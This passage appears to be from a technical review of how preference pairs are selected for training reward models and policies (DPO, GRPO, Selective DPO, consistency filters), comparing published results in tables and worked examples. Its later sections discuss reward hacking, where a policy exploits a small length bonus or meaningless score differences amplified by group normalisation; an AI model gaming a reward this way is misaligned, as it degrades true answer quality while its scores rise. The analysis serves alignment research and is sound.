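| 2 SD above mean | 1 SD above mean | 1 SD | 34.6% | 21.9% |
| Mean | 2 SD below mean | 2 SD | 38.8% | 24.8% |
| 1 SD above mean | 1 SD below mean | 2 SD | 43.7% | 29.6% |
| 2 SD above mean | Mean | 2 SD | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| 2 SD above mean | 2 SD below mean | 4 SD | 48.2% | 32.6% |
| Highest | Lowest | about 5.5 SD | 43.1% | 33.5% |

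The gap column assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, which the paper found to be a reasonable approximation.

For Llama, the three rows with a gap of 2 SD differ by 9 points. A study that changes only the gap may therefore be measuring the effect of the chosen answer's quality. When the chosen answer was 2 SD above the mean, widening the gap from 2 to 4 SD added less than half a point for Llama but almost 6 points for Mistral.

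Xiao and colleagues recommend using a rejected answer that scores two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the lowest-scoring one. For three of the four models, training on pairs with scores two standard deviations above and below the mean worked better than training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Training on the most extreme pairs produced the lowest loss but not the best policy, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting.

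The gap that worked best in the study is still far wider than most gaps in ordinary data. If scores are normally distributed, two randomly chosen answers differ by less than 1 SD about half the time, and by less than 4 SD more than 99% of the time. The study's evidence against extreme gaps therefore does little to support using close pairs. The closest pairs at the top of the range, which matched the highest-scoring answer with one 2 SD above the mean, did badly in all four models, with a win rate of only 25.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both answers in these pairs were good, so poor answer quality can't explain the result.

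### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers commonly build preference data by sampling *N* answers to a prompt and pairing the best, as the chosen answer, with either a random answer or the worst one from the same group. This widens the margin between the paired answers without any filter. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analysed what a reward model learns from such pairs.

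Their cleanest case draws the rejected answer separately from the same model. Let *F*(*y*) be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than answer *y*. When each single answer is rare, their result implies that the reward model learns a gap between answers *y* and *y*′ of about

$$(N-1)\,\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

For one answer at the 90th percentile and another at the 60th, the learned gap is 0.41 with *N* = 2, corresponding to a predicted preference of 60% for the better answer. The gap rises to 1.2 (77%) with *N* = 4 and 6.1 (99.8%) with *N* = 16. The data make the difference between the same two answers look larger, as extra frames do in a consistency filter.

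A wide learned gap is useful when data are scarce, because a small estimation error is less likely to reverse the ranking. But when *N* is large, most pairs include a top answer and few compare two mid-quality answers. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with connectivity, which is low when two reward functions can agree on the training comparisons and still differ on the test comparisons. Connectivity can fall exponentially as *N* grows.

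In a simulation that tested all kinds of pairs equally, large *N* gave higher accuracy with few training pairs. From 8,192 pairs on, *N* = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it beat *N* = 8 by up to 10%. The conflicting advice about easy pairs may be partly because wide gaps help a developer with little data, while variety matters more as the data grow. The result also qualifies the theoretical finding that close pairs carry more information each, because that finding leaves out how hard it is to learn from a small data set.

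The disadvantage of large *N* did not appear on real prompts. Pukdee and colleagues generated answers to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and treated a Skywork-Reward-V2 model's scores as ground truth. Training on 2,048 pairs with *N* = 16 matched the accuracy of training on 8,192 pairs with *N* = 2, though the larger set needed half as many generated answers. Small *N* caught up as the data grew but never did better than large *N*. The researchers suggest that the test set contained fewer of the comparisons that large *N* neglects.

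A consistency filter selects much less strongly than choosing the best of 16, so it should lose less variety. It also relies on noisy verdicts, whereas this analysis assumes that the judge always identifies the best answer.

### Agreement among reward models

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) reports the closest direct test of agreement filtering. It compares 13 methods of cleaning preference data on four public data sets, each time training one model on the cleaned data and another on the original.

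Four of the 13 methods measure label agreement with a committee of six public reward models. A model votes against a pair's label if it scores the rejected answer higher. A pair counts as unreliable if at least four models vote against its label in the majority version, or all six in the unanimous version. The developer then either removes the unreliable pairs or reverses their labels. Most of the other methods use one LLM judge, an average reward gap, or features of the text such as prompt complexity.

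Majority removal should tilt the data toward easy pairs, as a both-orders filter does, but less strongly. If the original label and each vote are independent draws from the Bradley-Terry model, majority removal keeps 66% of pairs at margin 0 and 95% at margin 3, compared with 50% and 91% for a both-orders filter without position bias. Unanimous removal keeps 98% and 96%, so it tilts the data very slightly toward close pairs. Unlike a consistency filter, both rules keep a pair on which the committee splits evenly.

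Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each version of the data and scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table gives the average score for the two committee methods that remove pairs, a single LLM judge (GPT-4o), and a method that removes the pairs with the smallest reward gaps.

| Data set | No cleaning | Majority removal | Unanimous removal | Single judge | Lowest gaps removed |
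|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 6.28 | 6.11 | 6.33 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.05 | 4.19 | 3.89 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.27 | 6.93 | 6.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.21 | 5.66 | 6.53 |

Majority removal had the highest average of all 13 methods on every data set. GPT-4o rated answers from models trained with it as good as or better than the baseline's in 65% to 77% of comparisons, but because these figures include ties, a model that had not improved could also score above 50%.

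Majority removal raised the average score in 30 of 32 cases across eight training algorithms and four data sets, and in 15 of 20 cases across five base models. Most of the exceptions in the base-model tests were on HelpSteer2, and the rest were on UltraFeedback. The gains were largest on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF.

The poor results for unanimous removal are harder to understand. Every pair that all six members vote against also has a majority against it, so unanimous removal discards only some of the pairs that majority removal does. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF it cut the average score almost in half, while majority removal raised it by a third. Unless the few pairs involved were extremely important, other differences between training runs must have been large, and the main results have no error bars. The evaluation may also favour the committee, since a reward model may rate responses similarly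 to the six that chose the data.

Yeh and Li examined 50 discarded and 50 retained pairs from HelpSteer2 to see what the majority rule had removed. Many of the discarded pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request to describe products without any information about them. As with the greetings in PRISM, removing such pairs probably does little harm. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs gave much worse results than removing the pairs on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, partly because some of the original labels had been right.

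On Anthropic-HH, the single judge and the committee usually disagreed when the two answers were of similar quality, and in some of these pairs both answers were harmful. Yeh and Li argue that a single judge, forced to choose, keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee with mixed votes is more likely to remove them. But under the rule as they state it, random votes would remove only 34% of these pairs, so the explanation works only if the committee tends to vote against the original labels.

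### How the test mix can hide a loss

A good overall score in these experiments doesn't rule out harm on close pairs, because the score depends on the share of close pairs in the test. A reward model with 95% accuracy on easy pairs and 60% on close ones scores 88% on a test with 80% easy pairs, but 77.5% on a test with equal numbers of both.

Now suppose that training on filtered data raises the accuracy on easy pairs to 97% and lowers it to 55% on close ones.

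| Test | Original model | Model trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% close | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| 50% easy, 50% close | 77.5% | 76.0% |

The filtered data look better on one test and worse on the other, even though the two models are the same in both. Filtering the test set as well makes the loss even harder to see. Suppose the easy pairs have a margin of 3 and the close pairs a margin of 0. A both-orders filter with *b* = 1 then turns a test split evenly between easy and close pairs into one with 69% easy pairs, and both models score about 84% on it.

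Few of the published results would show a loss on close pairs. Lin and colleagues sort GPT-4's verdicts by gap, but they report reward-model accuracy as a single figure for the whole test set and split win rates only into helpfulness and harmlessness. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but gains on easy pairs could have offset losses on close ones. He and colleagues report results by benchmark, Yeh and Li by data set, and Xiao and colleagues by model. The main gains that Deng and colleagues report are in overall AlpacaEval 2 scores.

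Those policy scores are even less direct, because they measure whether a judge likes the policy's answers, not whether a reward model can rank two similar answers. On the sleep question, a policy could score well by writing a good full-page plan even if it had learned nothing from the training data about when a single sentence would be better.

Pukdee and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of the mix. Besides the simulation, they varied the quality of the answers used to build the pairs and found that the best choice depended on the comparisons in the test. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the reward model is tested on telling harmful answers from acceptable ones, adding more low-scoring answers improved accuracy and adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where it is tested on telling correct solutions from plausible wrong ones,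 accuracy rose with fewer middle-scoring answers. They explain both results by the number of training answers whose quality lies between the two kinds compared in the test.

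## Training experiments that select pairs by difficulty for the model in training

A pair can have a large explicit margin and still be hard for the model in training. In one pair from Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small public preference data set, the task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen answer is correct, and the rejected one is too small by a factor of about ten. A judge with a calculator would pick the right number whichever answer came first, but a small language model that can't do the sum reliably has little basis for preferring one to the other.

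### Reading difficulty from the model

The implicit margin is the difference between the scores, β log(π/π-ref), that DPO gives to the chosen answer *y*-c and the rejected answer *y*-r:

$$\hat{m} = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Suppose β = 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 12 and that of the rejected answer by 2. The implicit margin is then 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 1. If the increases were 3 and 8 instead, the margin would be −0.5, so the model's implicit ranking of the two answers would contradict the label.

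The validation loss is the DPO loss on a pair that the model did not train on:

$$\mathrm{VL} = -\log \sigma(\hat{m})$$

The DPO loss on a pair is 0.31 at an implicit reward margin of 1, 0.69 at 0 and 0.97 at −0.5. To use this loss as a measure of difficulty, the pair has to be new to the model, because a model can memorise which answer won.

The table applies both measures to four pairs. The numbers are invented, but the first three pairs come from Argilla-dpo-mix-7k.

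| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put spaces between words: a clean answer beats a rambling one full of giggles | 4 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Add two large numbers: the right sum beats a wrong one | 4 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Punctuate a phrase: an answer padded with travel writing beats a plain one | 3 | −3 | 3.05 |
| Sleep advice: a full page beats one sentence | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.64 |

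### Dropping the hardest pairs

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* first tested whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. The study trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, ten times each on different samples of data. For each of 300 held-out pairs, it recorded the training step after which the implicit margin stayed above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in all 40 runs. Validation loss, which takes much less computation, gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

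Their method, Selective DPO, uses that ranking to choose the training data:

1. Split the data into two random halves and train a separate copy of the model on each with DPO.
2. Use each copy to compute the validation loss of the pairs in the other half.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, so that each pair has three losses, and average them.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss and train the original model on them, from easiest to hardest.

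Training on half of UltraFeedback with Selective DPO, rather than on all of it with ordinary DPO, raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. The paper reports these gains as 9 to 16%, meaning percentage points. Correcting for answer length reduces them to 12.0 and 6.7 points, and the researchers acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer answers. They took the ordinary DPO results from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gain.

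A more controlled comparison kept the training settings fixed and used the reward model ArmoRM as the judge. Including the difficult half of UltraFeedback in the training data lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

### Are the hard pairs mislabelled?

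To test whether wrong labels caused the harm, the researchers reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of Argilla-dpo-mix-7k and trained Mistral-7B on the result. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs. Mixing random pairs into every batch or changing the learning rate didn't prevent the fall either.

The result of the reversal test is evidence only against the idea that most of the labels on the hardest pairs were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong, which would not be expected to help. A better test, on UltraFeedback, reversed only the labels that ArmoRM flagged as mistaken. This raised the win rate by 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama, which suggests that the wrong labels ArmoRM can detect explain little of the harm.

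The paper's examples suggest a mixture of causes. The researchers consider two of the three pairs with the highest validation loss mislabelled, including the punctuation pair in the table. The labels they examined near the 60th percentile, where performance begins to decline, were correct. Those pairs involved skills such as long addition and translation from Japanese to Filipino.

Leaving out such pairs can weaken the skills they train. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO on half the data. Keeping 60% of the data raised the score to 28.6%. Part of the drop occurred because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test didn't accept. The other three models scored between 0.8 and 6.1 points lower than with ordinary DPO.

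### Model size and the best share of data

Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, adding pairs from easiest to hardest. Performance peaked at an estimated 64% of the data for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for the one with 7 billion and 81% for the one with 14 billion. The researchers conclude that whether a pair is too hard depends on the model's capacity.

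If the best share keeps rising by the same amount each time the model doubles in size, it reaches 100% at about 70 billion parameters. This estimate depends heavily on which models are used, ranging from about 115 billion with only the 3B and 7B models to about 50 billion with only the 7B and 14B models. It is also uncertain because the best share for each of the three models is the peak of a curve fitted to noisy results, all from one model family and one data set of about 7,000 pairs.

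The line may also level off before it reaches 100%, since a wrong label stays wrong at any model size. The data set seems to matter as much as model size. The researchers settled on 50% of UltraFeedback for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a smaller share than the 3B model could use on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k.

The trend is still a reason to be cautious about applying these results to much larger models, because a pair that harms a 7B model may be useful to a model ten times the size. A 7B model also gained less from a 3B model's ranking than from its own, so the ranking doesn't transfer perfectly even between neighbouring sizes.

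### Combining the two margins

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, start from a conflict in earlier advice. Some researchers recommended pairs with a large explicit margin and others recommended pairs with a small implicit one, but the same pair can be good by one standard and bad by the other. Their alignment-potential score combines the two:

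$$M_{AP} = |\,\text{explicit margin}\,| - |\,\text{implicit margin}\,|$$

A pair scores high when the reward model clearly separates its two responses and the policy doesn't yet. In the table, the addition pair scores 3.8. The spacing pair scores 1 because the policy has already learned most of the difference between its responses. The sleep pair scores only 0.1 because there is little difference to learn.

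The absolute values protect against mistakes by the reward model. In one real pair, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points higher, while the policy scored the right one 5.5 points higher. Subtracting the signed margins would give 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and rank this mislabeled pair near the top. With absolute values the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Among the top 10% of pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often when the score used absolute values.

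DPO's implicit margin is zero before training starts, because the policy and the starting model are identical. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate it from each answer's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. The ranking depends almost entirely on the explicit margin when β is very small, and on the implicit margin when β is very large.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B were trained on a selected 40% of the pairs in data sets built from UltraFeedback prompts. Compared with a random 40%, the selected pairs raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma, and the win rate on ArenaHard by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting pairs by either margin alone also helped, but less.

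The advantage was less regular when the models generated their own additional data. In one test, Huang and colleagues added 10,000 pairs to an initial 10,000 and trained Llama-3-8B on all 20,000. The table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the policy with its starting model.

| Source of the added pairs | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
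| More UltraFeedback prompts, unselected | 42.7% | 35.8% |
| New prompts, selected by explicit margin | 40.0% | 41.1% |
| New prompts, selected by alignment potential | 42.8% | 43.8% |

With DPO, selecting by alignment potential was barely better than adding ordinary prompts.

Selective DPO and alignment potential seem to favor opposite kinds of pairs, since Selective DPO keeps pairs that a model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The timing of the measurement may explain part of the conflict. For alignment potential, Huang and colleagues measure the implicit margin before preference training, when a small value may only mean that the model hasn't learned the distinction yet. Selective DPO measures it after the model has trained on half the data, so if a pair is still hard, training on similar pairs didn't help. Alignment potential also excludes pairs with small explicit margins, where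 labels are least reliable.

### Choosing the hardest pairs

That explanation doesn't work for *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, which selects the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margin, measured with a model that has already completed preference training. Validation loss falls as this margin rises, so that model's loss is highest on the selected pairs. Selective DPO would discard such pairs first, although it would measure the loss with copies of the model being trained.

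The researchers justify their choice by the size of the training signal. The DPO update for a pair is proportional to σ(−*m̂*), which is 0.50 at an implicit margin of 0 and 0.05 at a margin of 3, so the model learns little from a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. But at a margin of −3 the factor is 0.95, so a pair with a wrong label can produce an even larger update. The researchers leave negative margins out of their argument, but they rank the pairs with the most negative margins first. If the selecting model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, every selected pair has a negative margin.

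Reward models with 2 billion parameters nevertheless did better when trained on the selected pairs than on a random 10% of the data. Across four data sets, their overall accuracy on RewardBench was 1.3 to 4.0 points higher. On three of the four, training on all the data raised accuracy by a further 0.4 to 2.2 points. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning section and on Chat-Hard, its section of more difficult conversational comparisons.

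| Data set | Chat-Hard, random 10% | Chat-Hard, selected 10% | Chat-Hard, all data | Reasoning, random 10% | Reasoning, selected 10% | Reasoning, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 51.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 55.3% | 56.2% |
| Skywork | 64.3% | 77.9% | 68.9% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 59.8% | 64.3% | 60.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 69.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 77.2% |

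On Chat-Hard, reward models trained on the selected pairs scored higher than those trained on a random sample for all four data sets, and higher than those trained on the full data for three of them. This is some of the better evidence that hard training pairs help a reward model with hard comparisons, a benefit that an overall score can hide. On reasoning, the selected pairs were no better than random ones on average, and with Skywork, the model trained on selected pairs scored 22 points lower than the one trained on all the data.

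The effect on policies was smaller. Training an 8B Llama model with DPO on the selected pairs, rather than on a random 10%, raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.9 to 1.3 points.

The same study reports better results than Selective DPO, but this doesn't settle the disagreement. It describes Selective DPO as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match the procedure in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. The two studies also measure difficulty with different models and keep different shares of the data, and either difference could affect the result.

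Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, also favour hard comparisons, but their Hard Preference Sampling measures difficulty with an outside reward model. They generated 100 extra answers to each prompt and scored them. In training, the method compares the preferred answer with one rejected answer *y*, drawn with a probability that depends on its score *r*:

$$q(y) \propto e^{\gamma\, r(y)}$$

When γ = 5, an answer that scores one point higher is about 150 times as likely to be drawn, so most comparisons have a small explicit margin. Zou and colleagues raise γ from −5 to 5 during training, so the policy trains mostly on the worst answers at first and later on answers that score close to the preferred one.

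Zou and colleagues compared hard sampling with ordinary DPO, which paired the best answer with the worst. On HH-RLHF, ArmoRM scored the two policies almost equally, at 0.430 with hard sampling and 0.431 without. The average implicit margin on test pairs, measured without the factor β, rose from 0.35 to 2.72 with hard sampling. On PKU-SafeRLHF the margin hardly changed, from −5.44 to −5.36. Zou and colleagues treat a wider margin as a sign that the policy is less likely to produce harmful answers. A wider margin shows that the policy separates the two answers more strongly, but the margin could also widen on pairs that the policy already ranked correctly.

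Direct comparisons of the answers were more favourable to hard sampling. An LLM judge picked the hard-sampling policy's answer on 58.7% of HH-RLHF prompts and ordinary DPO's on 13.6%, with ties on the rest. Human raters gave the hard-sampling policy an average score of 3.93 out of 5 and ordinary DPO 3.82, but on only 30 prompts.

Each of the four methods would choose a different pair first from the table of examples. Selective DPO would keep the spacing pair, alignment potential would pick the addition pair, and the smallest-implicit-margin rule would pick the mislabelled punctuation pair. Hard Preference Sampling would favour comparisons like the sleep pair. Advice to train on "easy" or "hard" pairs therefore means little unless it specifies the margin and the model used to measure it.

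### Hard prompts

Difficulty can also be measured for each prompt, as in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. The researchers had the base model answer each prompt several times and counted the correct answers. They then ran GRPO on the 10% of prompts with the lowest success rates and, for comparison, on other selections of the same size. The table shows the accuracy gains on GSM8K in percentage points.

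| Model | Easiest 10% | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

Training on the hardest prompts gave far better results than training on the easiest, but only 1 to 5 points better than training on a random selection. On a second task, tracking objects as they changed places, the difference between the hardest and random prompts was 4 to 15 points, again in favor of the hardest.

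The explanation is that GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. If the model solves a prompt with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* answers contains both kinds is

$$1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}$$

If the model succeeds on a prompt with probability *p*, a group of eight responses has a 99% chance of including both successes and failures when *p* = 0.5, and an 8% chance when *p* = 0.99. The chance is zero when the model never succeeds, so a prompt can also be too hard to be useful. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the hardest prompts gave a usable signal in 34% of training steps, compared with 4% for the easiest.

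The groups that GRPO can use contain both correct and wrong answers, and a correct answer paired with a wrong one is an easy pair. The benefit of hard prompts in GRPO is therefore not evidence that close pairs are useful.

Hard prompts could be harmful in self-play, where a model generates its own answers and a reward model selects the preferred one for DPO. If all the answers to an open-ended prompt are poor, the reward model still scores one of them slightly higher, and DPO trains the policy towards it. By contrast, GRPO would skip a mathematics problem with no correct answers. He and colleagues found that pairs with high-scoring preferred answers make better training data, which suggests that this difference matters.

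### Hard for the judge

A consistency filter removes pairs that are hard for the judge, but these may not be hard for the model in training. The addition pair would pass if the judge can do the sum, but it would still be hard for a small policy. The sleep pair might fail because the judge's verdict keeps changing, although a policy could quickly learn to write longer answers from pairs like it.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* provides some evidence that the two kinds of difficulty are only loosely related. The researchers divided the pairs in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k into easy, medium and difficult groups by validation loss, then compared the groups' explicit margins from ArmoRM and GPT-4. Scores contradicted the label somewhat more often for difficult pairs, but the distributions overlapped so much that the margin was a poor guide to difficulty. The comparison used scores instead of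 flips, so it is indirect evidence about a consistency filter.

If the two were unrelated, the filter would remove the same share of pairs at every level of difficulty for the policy. In the worked example with *b* = 1, it would keep 62% of both the hard and the easy pairs. It would then produce neither the gains of Selective DPO nor the losses that might come from removing pairs with small implicit margins.

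The overlap would probably be larger if the judge were the policy itself or a closely related model. A model that can't add the two numbers might choose whichever answer came first, and the filter would then discard the pair.

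## Optimising a policy against a reward model trained on filtered pairs

A reward model's errors on close pairs affect the finished policy only if training depends on such pairs. It plausibly does, because once a policy writes mostly good answers, it can improve only by choosing among them, and the differences are small. Filtering also leaves the least data for these close comparisons. The relevant experiments studied other flaws in reward models, and none traced the effect of a consistency filter on the policy.

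### How close the comparisons get

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-*n* selection. The developer samples *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy itself. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gaps, in standard deviations (SD), are:

| Answers sampled | Best answer's lead over the second best | Best answer's lead over the average of the others |
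|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 1.88 |

The choice between the best answer and the runner-up gets closer as *n* grows. If one SD equals one point of score, a judge would prefer the better of two random answers about 76% of the time at the average gap, but would prefer the best of 16 to the runner-up only 62% of the time. However, the reward model must also rank the winner above the 14 other answers, most of which are clearly worse.

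GRPO instead compares each answer's score with its group's average. The difference is the answer's advantage, and its sign decides whether training makes the answer more or less likely. Suppose four answers score 2.0, 2.9, 3.2 and 4.3, for an average of 3.1. An error of 0.3 points in one score can reverse the update for either of the middle answers, but not for the other two.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) build a training method on this observation in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For each answer, they calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign of the advantage, and they give less weight to answers whose sign a small change would reverse. The method beat the alternatives in most of their tests on summaries and chatbot answers.

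As a policy improves, its samples also become more alike, at least on tasks with right and wrong answers. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of groups whose answers were all right or all wrong rose from about 40% to 69% while Qwen2.5-7B trained on a task of this kind. These groups give GRPO no learning signal when the rewards are only 0 or 1, but a reward model would still score each answer slightly differently, so the update would depend on those small differences.

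### The policy's answers and the training pairs

The pairs in a preference data set often come from other models or from an earlier version of the policy. To test how much this matters, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*) trained reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs sampled from the policy, Pythia-2.8B. They used ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth.

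| Share of prompts with pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

A reward model that ranked three-quarters of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly did little better than chance on the policy's own answers, which it would have to score during policy training. Even the reward model trained entirely on the policy's own pairs reached only 66%. This may be because two answers from one model are usually closer in quality than two answers from different models, but the paper doesn't report the margins.

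The mismatch grows as the policy changes. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show that if the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to the starting policy's answers generally isn't the best fit to the later policy's answers, even with unlimited pairs from the starting policy.

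Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same labels, with each pair weighted by how likely the current policy is to write its two answers:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_c)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r)}$$

If both answers in a pair are now three times as likely as at the start, the pair is weighted nine times as heavily. Ackermann and colleagues report that this weighting produced better policies than standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. A consistency filter would limit the benefit, because weighting cannot restore close pairs that the filter has deleted.

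### The effect of scale

Filtering can double the log-odds of the labels, and so the gaps that the reward model learns. The effect on the policy follows from the standard objective, which is the expected reward minus β times a penalty for leaving the reference model. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

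Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π-ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Doubling every reward changes the exponent to 2*r*/β, which equals *r* divided by β/2, so it has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty.

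For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to write answers A and B. If A scores 0.2 points higher, a judge would pick it 55% of the time, but the best policy writes it 88% of the time. If the reward model doubles the gap to 0.4, the best policy writes A 98% of the time. The policy already exaggerates a slight preference, and the inflated gap makes this worse. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the one that gives the best answers would largely undo the doubling, even without knowing about it.

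Scale does not affect best-of-*n*, because doubling every score leaves the same answer on top. Normalisation also removes a uniform factor. Some developers divide all rewards by their standard deviation over a data set, and standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation within its group. Dividing within groups can also correct a factor that differs between prompts, such as when scores are inflated more on code than on essays.

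Neither version corrects a distortion that affects some qualities of an answer more than others. Suppose an accurate answer scores 1 point higher than a longer one for correctness and 0.7 lower for length, so it is ahead by 0.3 overall. If filtering doubles the length gap, which a reward model can easily detect, but enlarges the correctness gap by only 20%, the difference becomes 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2. The longer answer now scores higher, and no rescaling will restore the original order. Whether real filters distort rewards this way is unknown.

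### The cost of confusing near-equals

The main objection to worrying about close pairs is that a wrong choice between answers of nearly equal quality loses little. If a reward model effectively picks at random between two answers 0.2 points apart, the average loss is 0.1 points. One wrong choice at a margin of 3 points loses as much as 30 of those random picks do on average. In best-of-16 selection, a reward model that can't distinguish the top two answers but rejects the other 14 still achieves 86% of the possible gain over a random answer.

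Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) provide some support in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels, treated each in turn as the truth, and measured how much a policy lost by optimising against one of the others. They then checked which kinds of test pair best predicted the loss. For best-of-*n*, these were pairs of a middle-ranking and a low-ranking answer. For PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that moved the policy further, they were pairs of a high-ranking and a middle-ranking answer. The most informative pairs thus contained higher-ranking answers when the policy was better, but they did not compare two top answers in either case.

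A reward error on an answer that is nearly as good as the best one can even help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) simulated a policy choosing among one answer worth 1, one worth 0.8 and many worth −1. When the policy was initially much more likely to write the 0.8 answer than the best one, training with the true rewards made it concentrate on the 0.8 answer and stall there for a long time. When they wrongly scored that answer −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

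The objection is convincing when errors are equally likely to favour either answer, but it fails when they consistently favour the same kind of answer. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it adds 0.3 points to the score of the longer of two answers. Suppose also that length is unrelated to quality and that the true margins are normally distributed around zero.

| SD of true margins | Longer answer chosen | Wrong choices | Average loss per pair |
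|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 56% | 6% | 0.01 points |
| 0.5 points | 73% | 23% | 0.03 points |

The loss is tiny in both rows, which is consistent with the objection. But when the answers are close, the bonus determines the outcome of nearly a quarter of the comparisons, and each time training pushes the policy towards longer answers. If each round of training makes answers 10% longer, which raises their reward model score by 0.1 points and lowers their true quality by 0.05, then after 20 rounds the answers are 6.7 times as long. Their score is 2 points higher and their true quality is 1 point lower, although nobody would have noticed the change in any single round.

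A consistency filter lets such a bias through, and it tends to discard the pairs that could correct it.

Group normalisation can greatly amplify a small bonus. If two answers score 5.00 and 5.01, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 2 and 8. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two samples, normalised GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses a related problem in language-model agents, where a small extra reward can dominate the update when every attempt in a group fails.

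*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards helps when they are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, leaving out the division raised win rates on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where reward models give nearly identical scores to similar images and the policy learns to exploit meaningless differences.

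### Reward over-optimisation

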